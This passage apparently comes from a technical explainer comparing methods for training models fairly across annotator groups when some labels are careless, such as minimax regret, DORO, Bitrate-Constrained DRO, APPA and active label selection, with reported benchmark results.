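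average of [2 × (answer − prediction) × f(item) − f(item)²]

Suppose the prediction for some kind of item is 0.2 below the group's true average. The adversary's best choice is f = 0.2, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Random variation around the average cancels out because f depends only on the item, so the maximum is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average, without the noise. Hastings and colleagues prove that, with squared loss and a rich enough adversary, minimising the worst group's value is equivalent to minimax regret. When one group answers attentively and the other answers at random, both methods predict 72.5%, the midpoint between 95% and 50%.

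The adversary can also overfit by memorising individual answers. Then f matches every error in the training data, which brings the noise back into the objective, so the researchers penalise complicated functions.

In a simulation, each group's true answers followed one of two curves, and the data for the lower curve were much noisier. Max-min loss moved towards the lower curve, while minimax regret and the adversarial method settled halfway between the two. In a noisy version of CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, max-min loss left blond men 28.9 points short of the best accuracy for their group. Both other methods reduced the largest shortfall of any group to 10.0 points. On the standard version, the largest shortfall was 10.0 points for max-min loss and minimax regret, and 13.3 for the adversarial method. The adversarial method's main advantage was speed, as it took about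 7.5 hours to train, compared with 12.5 for minimax regret.

An answer halfway between the two curves is sensible in the simulation because both curves describe real preferences. If one curve had come from annotators clicking at random, a developer would have wanted the other curve.

### Dropping the highest losses

A developer can also try to discard the bad labels during training. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) modifies methods that train on the examples with the highest losses, without group information. One version of these methods uses only the share α of examples with the highest losses. DORO first drops the share ε at the very top, on the assumption that these examples are outliers. With α = 10% and ε = 1%, it would drop the two examples with the highest losses in a batch of 200 and train on roughly the next 20. It repeats the ranking for every batch, so a dropped example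 can be used again once the model has changed.

Zhai and colleagues first showed that outliers cause much of the inaccuracy and instability of worst-case methods. They used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will commit another offence within two years. On the original 5,049 training examples, the worst-case methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss and retrained the model, doing this five times in total. After these 1,000 examples were removed, the worst-case methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training was only slightly affected, but the worst-case methods became much less accurate and unstable again.

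The flipped labels are the clearer evidence because they were certainly wrong. The first 1,000 examples were only hard to predict, and some may have described people who reoffended although nothing in their record suggested they would.

The next table gives accuracy on the worst group for the version that trains on the worst share α. CivilComments is a large set of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not.

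| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Highest losses | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| Highest losses after trimming (DORO) | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped on all three datasets, although the gain was small on COMPAS and the confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments. Zhai and colleagues also chose the final models using a validation set labeled by group, which a developer who does not know the groups would not have.

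The method can remove a minority's examples because sincere dissent also produces high losses. On CelebA, with α at 20%, the best value of ε, the fraction trimmed, was 0.5%, and accuracy on the worst group fell with heavier trimming. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of that data set, so trimming 1% could remove the whole group.

In the pool of a hundred annotators, about 10% of all labels contradict the majority view. Sincere dissent by the minority accounts for more than a third of these, careless answers for about a fifth, and slips by attentive people for the rest. If a model confidently predicts the majority view everywhere, all these labels have similarly high losses, and trimming removes more sincere dissent than carelessness. The damage is smaller if the model has learned which items people dispute, because dissent on those items then has a lower loss than a slip on an easy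 one. Trimming keeps most of the constant annotators' labels, since their answer, "not harmful", is the majority view on 70% of items.

### Extra weight only for subsets that are easy to describe

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) lets a set of examples gain weight only if a short description can identify it, because members of a real group often share some simple feature, while random mistakes turn up anywhere.

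"Bitrate-Constrained DRO" trains an adversary alongside the main model. For each example, the adversary receives the main model's internal features and the label, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to give higher weights to examples whose loss is above a threshold. The developer restricts the adversary, either by penalising the information that passes through a narrow layer or by using a linear layer with a penalty on large coefficients. The restriction prevents the adversary from memorising scattered labelling errors one by one, but it can still pick out a group such as waterbirds photographed on land, because that takes only one feature.

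In tests without added noise, the restriction improved accuracy for the worst group. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, that accuracy was 86%, compared with 76% for an unrestricted adversary. On CelebA, it was 81%, compared with 65%. JTT, which retrains a model with extra weight on examples that an earlier model got wrong, did equally well.

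When the researchers added random label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA, the restricted method clearly outperformed both JTT and the unrestricted adversary on the worst group. They explained the difference with a small simulation, in which JTT gave extra weight mainly to the mislabelled points, while a restricted adversary gave it to the true minority.

Careless errors are not always so scattered. In the example pool, the random annotators' wrong answers would be hard to describe. The constant annotators' wrong answers would be easier, because the adversary sees the label and could learn to pick out plainly harmful text labeled "not harmful". Errors by people who misread the same instruction might also fit a short description. If the developer gave the adversary each annotator's identity as a feature, even a random annotator would be easy to describe.

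The restriction can also exclude a sincere minority. A short rule covers the dissent of people who object to jokes about one religion, but people whose disagreement depends on tone and context that the model's features do not capture look like noise and gain no weight.

### Softer weights in preference training

Some recent methods keep the aim of helping the worst-off group but never give it all the influence. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, train one language model on rewards from many groups. After every step, the method updates a running score h for each group, made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the group's latest average reward. It then sets the group's weight:

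weight of group g ∝ e^((1 − h_g) / 0.1)

Rewards run from 0 to 1. A group whose reward is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and a group whose reward is 0.2 lower gets about 7.4 times. If three groups have rewards of 0.9 and a fourth has 0.7, the fourth gets about 71% of the weight. This favors the lowest group less than taking the minimum would, but still strongly. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average.

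Srewa and colleagues compared the three rules on two sets of opinion surveys. GlobalQA groups respondents by country, and OpinionQA groups US respondents by demographic. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers to a question by their popularity in each group. The table gives the worst-off group's score.

| Survey and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
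| GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 28% over averaging comes from the first row. Averaging did unusually badly there, leaving the worst-off group below 0.434, the model's score before this training. APPA improved on that starting score by 0.027. On OpinionQA the differences were small, and the minimum rule did better for the worst-off group with two of the three models. APPA usually did best in a second task, predicting what share of a group chose each answer. However, with Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA, the minimum rule had the higher average score, 0.823 against 0.780.

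In that second task, the reward measures how closely the model's prediction matches the group's spread of answers. Every group could in principle reach a perfect score, so a group does not look badly served merely because its members disagree. This reward resembles regret and has the same weakness. If a group consisted of people who clicked at random, the model would be rewarded for predicting an even split. Training would not reveal the problem, because each group keeps its data private and sends back only its rewards. Srewa and colleagues did not test careless respondents.

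### Sending new labels to uncertain people

A developer can also help a poorly represented person by collecting more of that person's answers. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a project in which a language model guesses everyone's preferences from their profiles and the developer can afford to replace only some of the guesses with human labels. Their method estimates how much each human label would help:

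score = μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

Here p is the first model's probability that the person prefers a given reply, and μ is the average probability from several other models. The method increases the score for people whose preferences the data have so far represented poorly, and for members of any group the developer wants to favour.

Rearranging the score shows what it rewards:

score = (p − μ)² + μ × (1 − μ)

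The first term measures how far the first model's prediction is from the others'. The second measures the uncertainty in the other models' predictions, and it is largest when μ is 50%. Suppose a person chooses at random and every model predicts 50%. The models agree completely, but the score is 0.25. For someone with a clear preference, the first model might predict 60% and the others 90%. A label would correct a real mistake, but the score is only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If all of both people's comparisons looked like this, the adjustment for badly represented people would widen the gap between them. At the strength used in the main experiments, the random chooser would start with nearly twice the other person's priority.

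The second term is the same kind of noise that minimax regret subtracts. The method also treats each new label as the truth, so even a random label counts as removing all the error on that comparison. The score cannot simply omit this term, though, because the models may be uncertain from having had little data on a minority's views, in which case the developer needs new labels. Asking a few people the same question twice before spending the rest of the budget would help distinguish noise from a lack of data.

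With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method did better than all the alternatives. In a collection of simulated people from Africa, the training labels had an average quality of 90.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 85.5 when the developer chose comparisons at random. For the worst-represented tenth, the figures were 87.5 and 81.8. Language models trained on such labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average gain from labelling every comparison. Ding and colleagues used simulated people for these training experiments and real survey answers only to test which labels the method selects. None of their tests included people known to answer carelessly.

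### No test yet on a mixed pool

None of these methods has been tested on a group of real annotators that included both known careless members and a minority with its own standard. Most of the experiments with wrong labels added them at random to data with one correct answer per item. CivilComments comes closer because its labels reflect human judgments of toxicity, but the groups in those experiments are sets of comments rather than annotators.

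DICES-350 would allow a small first test because its makers flagged the careless raters. But its raters' demographic traits are a poor guide to who disagrees, so a developer would first have to find a group of raters who share a standard.
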